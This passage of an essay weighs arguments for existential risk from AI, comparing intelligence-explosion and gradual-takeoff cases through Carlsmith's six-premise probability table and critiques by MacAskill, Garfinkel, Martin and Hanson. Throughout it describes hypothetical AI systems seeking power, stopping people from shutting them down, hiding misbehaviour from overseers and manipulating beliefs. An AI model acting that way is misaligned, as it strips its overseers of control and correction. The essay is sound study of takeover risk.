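The explosion-based argument requires an enormous gap between the best AI and the next-best AI, whereas the gradual argument, as Shah put it in his summary of Adamczewski, depends on the gap between AIs and humans. Carlsmith compares our position to that of chimpanzees, over whom humans collectively have power even though no single person or institution rules the world.

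In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano described how people might lose the ability to reverse such a change. He imagined humans delegating their work to 100 billion AI employees. By then, people would have no other way to get the work done, and the AIs could stop anyone who tried to shut them down.

This is a good substitute for one system's lead, and in one way a better premise, because it doesn't require predicting which project will win. But it requires misalignment to be more widespread. A single misaligned superintelligence is enough for catastrophe if it can dominate the world. If thousands of comparable systems exist and most of them do what people want, humans can use the reliable ones to restrain the others. Carlsmith accordingly describes the human position as "tenuous" in a world where basically all of the most capable systems seek power in unintended ways and drive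 most scientific and economic growth. Developers who use similar training methods may produce similar faults, which makes such widespread failure more plausible, but it is still a much larger assumption than the failure of one system.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith made the gradual argument easiest to check by giving each premise a probability, assuming all the earlier premises are true. His 2021 estimates cover the period up to 2070.

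| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks such as science or strategy, makes plans, and understands how gaining power would help it | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
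| 4. Some systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, causing more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The product is roughly 5 percent, the figure Carlsmith reported. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. Modest increases in the first five probabilities, to 74, 91, 46, 74 and 46 percent, would be enough to bring the product to 10 percent, though Carlsmith did not publish a new figure for each premise with his update.

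None of the six premises requires an intelligence explosion. Carlsmith distinguishes five kinds of dramatic takeoff: a fast one, one that breaks the historical trend, one that leaves a single group far ahead, one in which AI-driven feedback produces explosive growth, and one in which a particular system repeatedly improves itself. He thinks each could make an important difference, but he assumes none of them.

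The speed of takeoff still affects his probabilities. He has some doubt about premise 4, the trillion dollars of damage, partly because he expects warnings first and thinks people may respond to them. He also says that damage on that scale is far from certain to grow into complete disempowerment, especially if takeoff is slow. If an explosion made both of those steps certain and changed nothing else, the product of his probabilities would rise from about 5 percent to about 20 percent. So someone could consistently believe that the argument works without an explosion and that an explosion would make catastrophe nearly four times as likely.

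The figures are very uncertain. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for every premise, the total ranged from about 0.1 percent to about 40 percent, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending partly on his mood. Shah, writing in the Alignment Newsletter, put in his own numbers without looking at Carlsmith's and got 3 percent, then settled on about 4 percent. The two men's estimates are close, but both used the same six steps, and the choice of steps may affect the answer.

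People are often reluctant to call any single premise almost certain, so each extra premise tends to lower the final probability. Carlsmith knew about this problem and redid the argument with only three premises. He gave them 65, 35 and 20 percent, which multiply to 4.6 percent, though he conceded that he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. His estimate also leaves out catastrophes that violate one of the premises, for which he would have added a percentage point or two.

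Eli Lifland raised a different worry in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He suspected that Carlsmith's framing, which lists what has to go wrong, led readers to underestimate the risk. He thought it might be better to ask what has to go right for humanity to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If safety takes several successes in a row, the same reluctance to give extreme probabilities would raise the estimated risk. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, makes a related criticism of a different multi-step model, arguing that the relationships between its layers make doom more probable than it might first appear.

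These objections give good reason to distrust the exact figure of 5 percent, but they don't make the argument depend on an intelligence explosion. Someone who thinks the true number is 1 percent or 50 percent can get that result by changing the probabilities in Carlsmith's table, without adding a premise about takeoff.

### Why would nobody fix the problem early?

The gradual argument is most vulnerable to the objection that people would have time to fix misaligned AI. If AI improves slowly and misalignment is visible in weak systems, developers should be able to correct it before it becomes dangerous. In the version that Shah drew from Adamczewski's essay, it is unclear why they couldn't. Bostrom's argument avoids this difficulty because a sudden jump leaves practically no early stage in which to correct the AI.

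In response to the objection, Shah said that people might see the misalignment and still find it hard to fix, and that they might keep using the system because it was "aligned enough" for the work it was doing. Carlsmith illustrates the temptation to use such a system with a thought experiment about genetically engineered chimpanzees that are cleverer than people. The chimpanzees don't care about being helpful, but they will design vaccines in exchange for food and entertainment. In a pandemic, people would be under strong pressure to use them. Anyone who refused to use them in business or war would fall behind rivals who did.

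Shah's reply explains why people would tolerate a small fault in a weak system, but not why they would keep tolerating it as the damage grew. A company that tolerates an occasional lie from its AI would presumably react differently if the AI emptied the company's bank account. The argument supports a conclusion of catastrophe only if the fault becomes harder to see or the system becomes harder to give up.

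Carlsmith argues that the fault may become harder to see, because penalising an AI for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that developers can detect. More capable systems will also be better at predicting what their overseers will catch, so visible misbehaviour could fall either because the problem has gone away or because the systems have learned to hide it. Christiano adds that people who are good at stopping small failures may never see a medium-sized one, and so may not respond until it is too late.

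Dependence and competition could make the systems harder to give up. Christiano expected that a country that stopped using its most capable AI might fall behind economically and militarily. Carlsmith compares the problem to climate change. The first calculations of the greenhouse effect date from 1896, and scientists began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, but emissions were still a serious problem when he wrote in 2021.

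The comparison is less convincing than it looks, because a misbehaving AI may harm its owner immediately, while the damage from burning coal arrives slowly and falls mostly on other people. Carlsmith acknowledges this and gives counterexamples. Countries such as the United States cut back on nuclear power after several accidents, perhaps by more than was sensible, and societies have mostly refused to clone humans. A frightening AI failure might provoke a similar reaction.

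Shah expected people to deal with the problem if it arose. But he said this was mostly general faith in humanity, and that nobody had a good specific account of how the fix would work. Another commenter under Adamczewski's post was confident that a 200-year takeoff would be slow enough, but less sure about anything faster. In that commenter's scenario, accidents get worse for years or decades while countries argue about what to do, with some banning the research and others speeding it up.

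The early-fix objection weakens the gradual argument without refuting it. Bostrom could say that there would be no time to correct a mistake, whereas his successors have to predict that companies and governments will have the time and still fail to use it well. Such a failure is possible and has precedents, but someone with more confidence in institutions could accept the rest of the argument and still expect things to turn out fine.

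### Which premises survive

Carlsmith's argument overlaps heavily with Bostrom's. Both think AI could greatly outperform humans at the tasks that bring power, that intelligence does not guarantee good goals, and that a wide range of goals gives a system reason to seek power. Both also expect a capable misaligned system to hide what it is doing. Carlsmith drops Bostrom's premises of a rapid transition and a single dominant system, then adds premises about why people would build and use risky AI. He says that the basic argument has stayed fairly constant for him, and that he never regarded a discontinuous takeoff as essential to it. Judging by the premises alone, this looks like the kind of revision Lakatos considered normal.

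Christiano's part about influence-seeking systems shares much more with Bostrom's argument than his part about measurement does. The first part keeps the claim that many different goals lead to power-seeking, and it includes something very like a treacherous turn. It puts more weight on training, which may select for influence-seeking behaviour, than on what a superintelligence would work out for itself. The part about measurement keeps the idea that powerful systems could pursue the wrong targets, but the police force in its example could suppress complaints without any AI having a secret plan.

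The arguments made by Kulveit and colleagues and by Kasirzadeh share very little with Bostrom's beyond the possibility of existential catastrophe, so they are better described as replacements for his. If advanced AI never sought power, Bostrom's and Carlsmith's arguments would fail, but people could still lose influence as AI took over their work, and a weakened society could still collapse after a modest shock.

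## Who changed their argument, when, and whether they said so

Bostrom's argument and Carlsmith's may differ because people retreated from one to the other, or only because different people made them. The charge of motte-and-bailey depends on which explanation is right, so the names and dates matter. The table covers five people whose positions are fairly easy to date. All have already come up except Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute who examined the classic arguments for weaknesses.

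| Person | Earlier position | Later position | Announced a change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 2008: self-improvement is the biggest of several reasons to expect a jump | 2017: self-improvement is one input into "capability gain" | Yes |
| Christiano | 2014: doubts that one project would dominate | 2018–19: gradual takeoff, with its own routes to failure | Had no reversal to announce |
| Carlsmith | Never thought a sudden takeoff essential | 2021: six premises, none of them a jump | Had no reversal to announce |
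| MacAskill | Before 2020: 20% existential risk this century | 2020: 1%. 2025: takes an intelligence explosion seriously | Yes, both times |
| Garfinkel | Found the classic arguments convincing | 2018–20: has serious doubts about them | Yes |

### The old guard and the newcomers

Yudkowsky comes closest to swapping one premise for another. In 2017 the AI researcher François Chollet criticised the idea that a "seed AI", slightly better than humans at solving problems, would design ever better AIs and leave humans far behind. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes Yudkowsky's reply. He agreed that this was more or less what he had meant when he coined the term in 1998, but said he would now talk about "capability gain", meaning how an AI's power grows with more resources and further optimisation, including but not limited to self-improvement. He pointed to Go-playing programs, which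 had recently improved very quickly without anything he would call a seed AI.

He named the old idea and said what had replaced it. The change was also smaller than it looks, because self-improvement had been only one of his reasons in 2008. In 2017 he changed his mind about the mechanism but still expected rapid growth. However, "capability gain" is much vaguer than "seed AI", and almost any impressive result could count as an example of it. His example of a program that becomes brilliant at Go shows that AI can improve quickly at a task. It doesn't show that an intelligence explosion is possible, because getting better at Go doesn't make a program any better at designing Go programs.

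Christiano, by contrast, seems never to have held the view he supposedly abandoned. In the 2014 reading group on Bostrom's book, he already doubted that one firm could take over the world. The same year he wrote that the problem of keeping an AI stable while it improves itself would be solved as a special case of reasoning under uncertainty, which suggests he didn't see it as the central danger. His 2019 account of gradual failure added detail to an old disagreement with Yudkowsky.

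Scenarios with many AIs had also appeared by 2018. Bostrom gave a chapter of *Superintelligence* to outcomes in which no single system dominates, though he spent far more of the book on a single winner. Kaj Sotala's 2018 survey of catastrophic scenarios included some with several AIs and some with AIs that fell short of total dominance. The beginnings of a gradual argument were therefore in print before anyone accused the field of retreating.

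### What MacAskill actually complained about

MacAskill had co-founded the effective altruism movement, which had steered a good deal of money and many careers towards AI safety, and he had put a lot of weight on the old argument himself. In a long interview published in January 2020, *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house* (Wiblin and Harris, 2020), his objections are more specific than the remark people usually quote.

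One of MacAskill's complaints was that Bostrom's argument did not fit how people were now building AI. Bostrom's book spends four pages on deep learning, he said, and came out just as deep learning took off. In the classic scenario, somebody gives a command to an already enormously powerful agent, which carries it out literally. In machine learning, developers begin with a weak system and make it smarter in stages. MacAskill compared this to watching a child grow up, except that developers can switch the system off and start again. Learned systems were also getting good at fuzzy concepts such as "cat", even if they sometimes mistook an avocado for a cat. He thought it would be a very weird world in which people built human-level AI without fixing errors like that.

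The comparison with a child is a good reply to concerns about an AI that is powerful from the start, but it doesn't help much if the AI learns to behave well only while somebody is watching, which is what Carlsmith worries about.

MacAskill was also unhappy with the replacement arguments. Christiano now expected AI systems to gain power gradually while remaining somewhat misaligned, which MacAskill thought was continuous with existing problems of capitalism. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, had become worried about "inner optimizers", trained systems that pursue a goal other than the one they were trained on, much as evolution produced people who don't try to have as many children as possible. MacAskill found it "kind of strange" that the arguments had shifted. He said the new ones might be great, but for a claim this big he wanted "more than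 a couple of blog posts from a single person".

Robert Wiblin, interviewing MacAskill, suggested that he sounded jaded because completely unrelated arguments had replaced the old ones but reached the same conclusion. MacAskill replied that they were not completely unrelated. Wiblin then said in defence that machine intelligence would be so transformative that people would naturally imagine many ways for it to change the world, and some of those would turn out wrong. MacAskill answered that existential catastrophes have a very low base rate and that he had been relying on one specific argument. Without it, he said, AI might be as important as electricity or steel, but "steel isn't an existential risk".

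MacAskill seems right here. Wiblin's defence explains why people kept thinking that AI was a big deal after an argument failed, but they need a separate argument to keep thinking that AI might end human civilisation.

### From 20 percent to 1 percent

In the same interview MacAskill explained why his estimate of existential risk this century had dropped from 20 percent to 1 percent. He had been deferring to his friend and fellow philosopher Toby Ord, whose estimate came mostly from AI. When MacAskill started writing a book on the subject, he decided to work out what he thought himself, so he said the question to ask was why he had arrived at 1 percent rather than why he had moved. He didn't describe the drop as a result of giving up the intelligence explosion argument.

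He gave several reasons for starting somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percent:

- Extrapolating from the last century, he would not go above 0.1 percent.
- Governments have a huge incentive to prevent extinction. Cutting the risk by one percentage point would save 3 million American lives in expectation, worth $30 trillion if a life is worth $10 million, so a high risk would mean that people were making wildly irrational decisions.
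- People tend to be too cautious about dangerous new technology, at least in peacetime. He expected about 90 percent of the risk to come from wars or something similar.
- Forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website, gave roughly a 0.5 percent chance of a catastrophe killing more than 95 percent of people by 2100, and killing everybody is much harder.

None of these concerns whether takeoff is sudden. Wiblin thought that 1 percent was massively overconfident, but when MacAskill asked him to leave out AI, he agreed that the number was plausible. He said that diseases and nuclear winters leave survivors in places like New Zealand, whereas an AI could go looking for them. So they disagreed almost entirely about AI, the risk on which the last century's record offers the least evidence. The argument from incentives is also weaker than it looks, because a government can badly want to survive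 and still race a rival that it fears more.

Carlsmith's later figures give a rough idea of how much of MacAskill's drop from 20 percent to 1 percent the intelligence explosion could explain. That drop is about a 25-fold fall in the odds, from 1:4 to 1:99. Removing the explosion from Carlsmith's calculation lowered the total from about 20 percent to about 5 percent, a nearly fivefold fall in the odds. Another fivefold fall would have to come from something else, such as no longer deferring to Ord. The comparison is crude, because Carlsmith counted only AI and stopped at 2070, but it is a reason not to use MacAskill's two numbers to measure how much the explosion contributed to the risk.

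### Would sound arguments have been replaced?

Around this time, commenters on an online forum argued about what the shift proved. One, who thought about AI risk a lot but doubted the main arguments for it, said that if the old arguments had been sound, researchers would have refined them. Some new ideas did look like refinements. For example, the worry about inner optimizers splits the old problem of giving an AI the right goal into choosing the right training objective and making sure the trained system pursues it. But the commenter could not find anything in Bostrom that matched Christiano's scenario of gradually losing control through bad measurements.

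Another commenter replied that fields add arguments as they grow, so a researcher who writes about a problem Bostrom missed gives no reason to doubt Bostrom. A third reply was that much of the shift came from different people writing, not from the same people changing their minds. The sceptic accepted this but thought the shift was still evidence against the old arguments, because newcomers who found them convincing would have used them too.

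What newcomers chose to write about is weak evidence of what they believed. Researchers get little credit for restating a well-known book, so newcomers would write about new problems even if they fully agreed with Bostrom. Another participant added that well-funded organisations had reason to choose problems on which they could show progress. An explicit statement that they reject the old argument is much better evidence, and some newcomers made one. Rohin Shah said around the same time that he and several other researchers who had given interviews on the subject were relatively unconvinced by the traditional arguments and thought discontinuities relatively unlikely. People who say this in public are openly conceding that the old case was weaker than its reputation.

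People also disagreed about whether the old ideas had been a waste. The sceptic noted that few people outside MIRI now worked on stable self-improvement, and took such changes as a reason to doubt that early safety work would be much use later. Someone else answered that researchers may have needed to work through the wrong ideas to find better ones. They could both be right, and if so, people should be modest about the current arguments too.

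### Martin's defence: the old argument inside the new one

Sammy Martin's *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, the most developed reply to MacAskill, appeared within two months. Martin argued that the field had not changed its basic assumptions and had only become less confident about a discontinuity. He took the charge seriously, and said that a complete change in assumptions would suggest that researchers had not become much less confused in a decade.

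Martin's argument depends on the difference between a sufficient condition and a necessary one. The old argument shows that an AI better than humans at every relevant skill would also be better at improving AI, so progress must be very fast by that point. This makes human-level ability sufficient for fast growth, but not necessarily required, so growth might speed up earlier. Adding effort to AI today brings fairly modest gains, and if the old argument works, adding effort at human level would bring enormous ones. Martin thought the real dispute was about what happens in between.

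To argue for a discontinuity, Yudkowsky and Bostrom must also claim that there is a threshold below which an AI's attempts at self-improvement die out and above which each improvement leads to more. Without a threshold, AI that speeds up research a little will arrive before AI that speeds it up a lot. Martin pointed out that this makes the gradual route to human level quicker, if the research is equally hard either way.

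A simple calculation shows how much quicker it could be. Suppose that at today's pace people would need 30 years to reach human-level AI, and that human-level AI would make research ten times faster. If the whole speed-up arrives at the end, they need the full 30 years. Now suppose that it builds up smoothly, so that research runs at 10^*a* times today's pace once AI has covered a fraction *a* of the distance. The time needed is

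30 × ∫₀¹ 10^(−*a*) *da* = 30 × 0.9 / ln 10 ≈ 11.7 years.

In an invented example, the first half of the distance takes 8.9 years and the second half only 2.8. The example shows why someone could stop expecting a sudden jump and become more worried about how little time is left.

Martin also looked for independent evidence of a threshold. He answered Yudkowsky's comparison of chimpanzees and humans with Christiano's argument that evolution was not selecting for the ability to develop technology. On this account, chimpanzees live in ways that reward other abilities, and human intelligence grew quickly but continuously once social competition started to reward it. When a reader asked for references from biology, Martin relied on Christiano's argument rather than biological research, so this part of the case is less well supported than the rest.

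The remaining disagreement was about what advanced AI will be like. Rob Bensinger of MIRI, in what he admitted was an unfair caricature, compared it to two people arguing about atomic bombs before anyone understood nuclear physics. One thinks of the bomb as better TNT and the other as a small Sun, and neither can settle the matter by looking at the history of explosives.

### Does this answer MacAskill?

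Martin shows that Christiano and Yudkowsky can both believe that a superhuman seed AI, dropped into a world with no other AI, would improve itself explosively. Someone who moves from Yudkowsky's view to Christiano's has kept that belief and dropped the idea of a threshold. Christiano's remark that the field broadly agreed about what would follow human-level AI supports this reading, though it is only his impression of his colleagues.

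But the shared belief is about growth, whereas MacAskill's main doubts were about catastrophe. In the interview, he called the argument that AI could start a new era of faster growth "pretty good", with some caveats, but gave such a speed-up only about a 10 percent chance this century. So he could accept Martin's point about human-level AI and still ask why fast growth should kill anyone or take away their future.

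If Christiano is right, Martin's scenario of a seed AI in a world with no other AI will never happen, because slightly weaker systems will already be everywhere when the first superhuman AI arrives. The explosion argument would still be true of that scenario, but Bostrom's reasons for expecting one system to take over would not automatically apply to a world with many AIs. Martin wrote that the explosion argument, together with claims such as the orthogonality thesis, was enough to bring alignment to people's attention. That requires much less than showing that catastrophe is likely. This weaker claim would be a motte if someone used it to defend a 20 percent risk, but Martin did not use it that way.

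One of Christiano's two routes to failure barely uses the shared premise. Police forces that learn to suppress complaints could become a disaster even if AI never improved itself. The continuity Martin describes fits the gradual argument's account of influence-seeking systems much better than its account of measurement.

He did not try to provide the properly written-out case MacAskill had requested. MacAskill had asked for it as a reason to believe the conclusion, and a resemblance between two arguments cannot provide that reason.

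### Garfinkel's verdict on both sets of arguments

Garfinkel reached a similar view more gradually. He found the classic arguments quite convincing when he first came across them, then gave a talk in 2018 called *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*. He set out his doubts in a long interview published in July 2020, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020).

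He thought the classic arguments relied on fuzzy concepts such as "optimisation power" and on toy thought experiments, and he saw no clear reason to expect a massive jump in a single system's abilities. He also questioned the idea that human preferences are too subtle to teach a machine. People can't write down precisely how to recognise a face or fly a helicopter, yet machines had learned to do both.

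His most interesting objection was to instrumental convergence. Even if most possible goals would be dangerous, he said, we can't infer from that which goals an AI will have. Most possible aeroplanes have at least one window open. If a plane has 100 windows, each either open or closed, only one of about 10^30 arrangements has every window shut, but engineers build that one. The risk depends on whether the process that picks the design tends to pick safe ones.

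This objection weakens an argument that relies only on counting possible goals. It weakens Christiano's version less, because that version is already about the training process and starts from what training rewards. On this point the newer argument looks stronger than the one it replaced, though people had spent far less time writing it up.

Garfinkel summed up by saying he did not much agree with the arguments people had worked out in detail, while those he found more sympathetic "just haven't been fleshed out that much". Many of the newer arguments consisted of a couple of blog posts from the past year. If the whole case had rested on those posts, he would not have felt comfortable telling people to spend millions of dollars on it or change their careers.

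He still wanted the field to grow, because few people were working on AI safety and it offered some plausible ways to improve the long-term future, when he knew of no certain ones. This is consistent with his criticisms, since a cause can be worth funding even if disaster is fairly unlikely, provided the alternatives are also uncertain. He objected to the message that AI was so much more important than everything else that people doing other good work should drop that work. He also thought that gradual progress would give people useful warnings, which made him less worried about being caught by surprise.

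*A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on Scrutinizing Classic AI Risk Arguments* objected that a number of the arguments Garfinkel criticised do not appear in *Superintelligence* or the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate. Howie Lempel, who had interviewed Garfinkel, answered that there were written versions of some of Garfinkel's criticisms, and the reply's author admitted that dismissing those documents early might have been a mistake. The objection is still a fair one to raise about the whole dispute, because it is hard to say exactly when somebody stopped making an argument if careful readers can't agree on what it was.

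MacAskill and Garfinkel had both identified a real gap. For a while, people were asking others to commit money and careers on the basis of a conclusion whose best-documented argument many researchers no longer found convincing, and whose newer arguments existed mostly as short posts. Carlsmith's 2021 report filled much of that gap with premises that critics could dispute one by one. The report came out after the criticism, but this is only weak evidence that people were looking for a premise to fit the conclusion, because Christiano's essays came before MacAskill's interview and a long report takes time to write.

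### MacAskill changes his mind again

By 2025 MacAskill had moved most of the way back on how fast AI might advance. In an interview that year with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation he co-founded, he said he took seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years. He took an intelligence explosion "even much more seriously" than before, and had reorganised his research around preparing for one.

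MacAskill was open about having been wrong. His earlier scepticism had relied on what he called the outside view. He had argued that it would be very surprising if we happened to live at the most important moment in history, and that the pace of technological progress had been stable for a century. Taking the inside view means looking at the mechanism that drives a particular trend and following the trend even when it breaks the larger pattern. In early 2020, for instance, anyone who took the exponential growth of COVID-19 cases seriously could see that ordinary life was about to change. MacAskill had informally tracked which approach predicted better, and he thought that people in his circles who used the inside view had done well on the pandemic, vaccines, solar power and the scaling of AI.

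That is an honest reason but not a very strong test, because successes recalled from memory tend to leave out the failures. He wished he had kept score more formally, and he acknowledged that superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, did not share many of his new views. His other evidence was more direct. AI models were doing fairly well on tests of machine-learning research, the skill an explosion would need, and companies were increasing their investment at a rate they could not sustain for long, so he expected unusually large advances over the next five to ten years.

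MacAskill had criticized the intelligence explosion claim. When he later defended it, he did so under questioning about his old position and gave evidence that had not existed in 2020. This counts against a hostile reading in which the bold claim returned once critics had stopped challenging it. He also went beyond Bostrom's argument by starting from an intelligence explosion and considering what could go wrong besides an AI takeover, such as governments having to make decisions far faster than people can think. He treats the explosion as a claim about how quickly the world might change, and uses it to argue for a wider set of dangers than the takeover risk that made it famous.

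## How much urgency should survive without an explosion

Someone who stops expecting an intelligence explosion should usually worry less about AI, but how much less depends on what they mean by "urgent". The word covers four separate judgements, and dropping the explosion changes them by different amounts and in different directions.

| Part of urgency | Question | Effect of dropping the jump |
|---|---|---|
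| Probability | How likely is a catastrophe? | Lowers it, unless gradual progress is just as dangerous |
| Nearness | How soon could it happen? | May bring it closer, because weaker AI speeds up research |
| Irreversibility | Could people recover? | Makes early mistakes easier to undo, but a catastrophe would still be permanent |
| Need for work in advance | Must people prepare before they can see the danger? | Lowers it, probably more than the other three |

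### How far the probability should fall

All the numbers in this example are invented. An observer thinks there is a 70 percent chance of a jump, a 50 percent chance of catastrophe if there is one, and a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if there isn't. The total risk is

0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.38.

The observer then learns how steadily AI has improved with computing power and cuts the chance of a jump to 20 percent. If nothing else changes, the total falls to

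0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18.

To stay at 38 percent, the observer would have to put the chance of catastrophe in a gradual takeoff at 35 percent instead of 10. Evidence that progress is gradual makes such a takeoff more likely, but it doesn't show that the takeoff would be more dangerous. The observer needs a separate reason for the higher estimate, such as experiments in which developers repeatedly fail to remove misalignment from their models.

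The total risk falls by the drop in the chance of a jump multiplied by the difference between the two risks, here 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. So someone who always thought a gradual takeoff was nearly as dangerous as a sudden one has very little to revise. Carlsmith's probabilities imply a risk of about 20 percent with an explosion and 5 percent without one. With those figures, the same drop in the chance of a jump would lower the total risk from 15.5 to 8 percent, again by about half.

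The jump may still account for most of the remaining risk. In the invented example, it contributes 35 of the original 38 percentage points and 10 of the remaining 18. Few gradualists rule it out completely. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that even Christiano gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. If we count his fast takeoff as a jump and use his figure in the example, the total risk is 23 percent, and more than two-thirds of it comes from the jump. A person can therefore expect gradual progress and still worry mainly about a jump.

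Thorstad thinks the singularity hypothesis deserves little confidence, partly because good ideas become harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort behind each doubling of computer hardware capacity rose about eighteen-fold. He commends people who try to argue for existential risk without the hypothesis, but thinks they have more to prove than Bostrom did. Like Adamczewski, he thinks a slow takeoff makes it harder for any one system to dominate the world. If AI systems have only fairly ordinary powers, such as hacking, money, social influence and access to weapons, people arguing for the risk have to show that these are enough to cause an existential catastrophe. Thorstad points out that even using every existing nuclear weapon to try to kill everybody would probably fail.

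Thorstad's point about dominance is less of a problem for Carlsmith, who doesn't need a single winner. The nuclear comparison is a useful reminder of how hard it is to destroy humanity, but it isn't exact, because a missile does nothing more after it lands, while hostile AI systems could keep survivors from recovering. Thorstad also complains that Carlsmith says little about how these ordinary powers would let AI disempower humanity permanently by 2070. Anyone who wants to move from 10 to 35 percent has to supply that argument.

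### Suspicious convergence

In 2016 Gregory Lewis, a doctor involved in effective altruism, described a pattern he called suspicious convergence. In his example, Oliver argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. Eleanor says she is mainly interested in human welfare, and Oliver replies that donating to the opera turns out to be best for that too.

Oliver's claim is surprising even if the arts and human welfare go together to some extent. People who run fast also tend to throw well, but the best runner in a large group is rarely the best thrower. Eleanor may reasonably suspect that Oliver chose the opera first and looked for reasons afterward. Lewis added that Oliver could be biased and still be right, so she should also examine his arguments.

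If someone ranked AI as the world's most urgent problem because they expected an intelligence explosion, then stopped expecting one but kept AI first by the same margin, they would look a lot like Oliver. Lewis thought one warning sign was changing your mind without changing closely related beliefs. MacAskill doesn't fit this pattern, because his estimate of existential risk fell from 20 percent to 1 percent.

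The suspicion has limits. Oliver's two goals have little to do with each other, but Bostrom and Carlsmith share most of their premises about goals and power, so it isn't very surprising that they reach similar conclusions. And after one argument for AI risk is dropped, the claim that AI is still among the most serious risks is much easier to believe than the claim that it is exactly as serious as before.

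Concern about AI may also rest on several independent routes to catastrophe. Suppose there are three, each with an invented probability of 10 percent. The chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. Ruling out one route lowers it to 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent. With several routes, most of the concern survives the loss of one, but anyone who had counted all three should still lower their estimate by about eight percentage points.

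By contrast, someone who had counted only the explosion would have started with an estimate of 10 percent. If they discover the other two routes while abandoning the explosion, their estimate should rise to 19 percent. That would be a good reason to become more worried after losing an argument, but they should be able to say what they discovered and when. MacAskill was asking for this when he complained about the shortage of written arguments.

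### Gradual progress can bring powerful AI sooner

Without a jump, the danger can also come sooner, because AI slightly below human level helps build the systems that follow it. In the earlier calculation based on Martin's argument, this help shortened the wait for human-level AI from 30 years to less than 12.

*Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, by Scott Alexander, makes a similar point with a graph that overlays the curves for a "slow" and a "fast" takeoff. The slow curve is higher at every point. AI in the slow scenario is already doing a lot before the breakthrough happens in the fast one.

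If gradual progress and a sudden jump require the same amount of research, the gradual path reaches human level earlier. But forecasters don't know how much research remains and have to estimate it from what they can see. A gradualist expects AI to transform the economy before it becomes dangerous, so an ordinary-looking economy suggests that the danger is at least a few years away. Someone who expects a jump can't infer this, because they think the economy would look ordinary until the jump. So while the economy looks ordinary, the gradualist may have the later forecast. A gradualist who sees AI start to speed up research loses this reason to expect a delay, and should then expect further progress to come quickly.

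An earlier start to a long takeoff isn't necessarily worse than a later start to a short one. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it, so starting earlier can be worthwhile if it makes takeoff longer. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly human-level AI.) It also suggests that starting soon makes a gradual takeoff more likely, because developers don't yet have a large stock of unused computing power to use on a new system. A ban on large training runs would let that stock build up, and ending the ban later might cause the sudden jump that gradualists had stopped expecting.

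This is a reason to be careful about treating delay as the obvious response to a nearer danger. But it depends on companies using a long takeoff to fix problems. If they spent the extra years racing each other, the time during takeoff would lose much of its special value.

### Hanson's case for waiting

Hanson (2017), in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, argued that most of the case for urgent action disappears without an explosion. He compared AI systems to organizations. Firms, cities and nations are already more powerful than most individuals, and in his view smarter, yet they mostly remain under control. People rely on law, competition, social norms and politics to control them, and rarely approve an organization's every action or study its motives.

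An organization that loses control of its systems can lose its investment and face lawsuits and retaliation, so it has good reason to be careful. Outsiders don't need to pay much attention to how it manages itself. Hanson saw no obvious reason for the same arrangements to fail for AI. Because people knew so little about what future systems would look like, he thought society should mostly wait and deal with problems as they arose.

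Hanson made an exception for foom, a scenario in which a small team's AI becomes, within hours to months, better than the entire rest of the world at stealing resources or improving itself. Courts and competitors might then be unable to restrain it, so safety would depend much more on the initial design. He stressed that foom requires one initially small team to outdo everybody else put together, including other teams with similar AI. Machines could soon become much smarter than people, and the world economy could grow much faster, without this happening.

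He saw only one other good reason for society to worry now, which was a wish to keep all future generations under the control of the present one. He thought this would be very hard and not obviously worth doing. On his account, someone who rejects that goal and thinks foom is unlikely should put a much lower value on working on AI risk now.

His argument from incentives works best for small disasters. A company worth $100 billion cannot pay for $1 trillion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent the accidents that matter most. The comparison with organizations also depends on people running them. Voters can remove a government, and employees can refuse an order or report a crime. Kulveit and colleagues worry that these checks will weaken as AI replaces the people whose cooperation institutions now need.

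*Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, a direct reply to Hanson, gives four reasons to hurry even if no single AI takes over the world:

- Property rights may not survive a large gap in ability between humans and AI, even if many AI systems advance together.
- Giving an AI the right values and keeping them stable is likely to make it more expensive to design and run. If the first human-level systems lack those values, safer ones may never catch up.
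- AI may gain control of the economy at a pace that is slow for AI but quick for us. Human values could end up with a tiny share of the universe even if everyone respects property rights.
- Superintelligent AI may arrive soon after human-level AI and manipulate people's beliefs through propaganda, cults or philosophical arguments. People would then need an equally capable AI on their side to protect their minds.

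These reasons are mainly about irreversibility. With a sudden jump, people might not be able to recover from the first serious mistake. In a gradual takeoff, they could recover from many early mistakes but might still tolerate enough of them to lose control permanently.

A commenter challenged the claim about cost, pointing out that developers have to make their systems reasonably controllable because nobody wants an AI they can't control. The commenter added that fully aligning an AI with human values is a different and probably much harder problem. The incentives Hanson describes apply much better to control. Customers will notice if an AI ignores their instructions, but they may not notice or care that an obedient AI would pursue something terrible if it no longer had to obey them.

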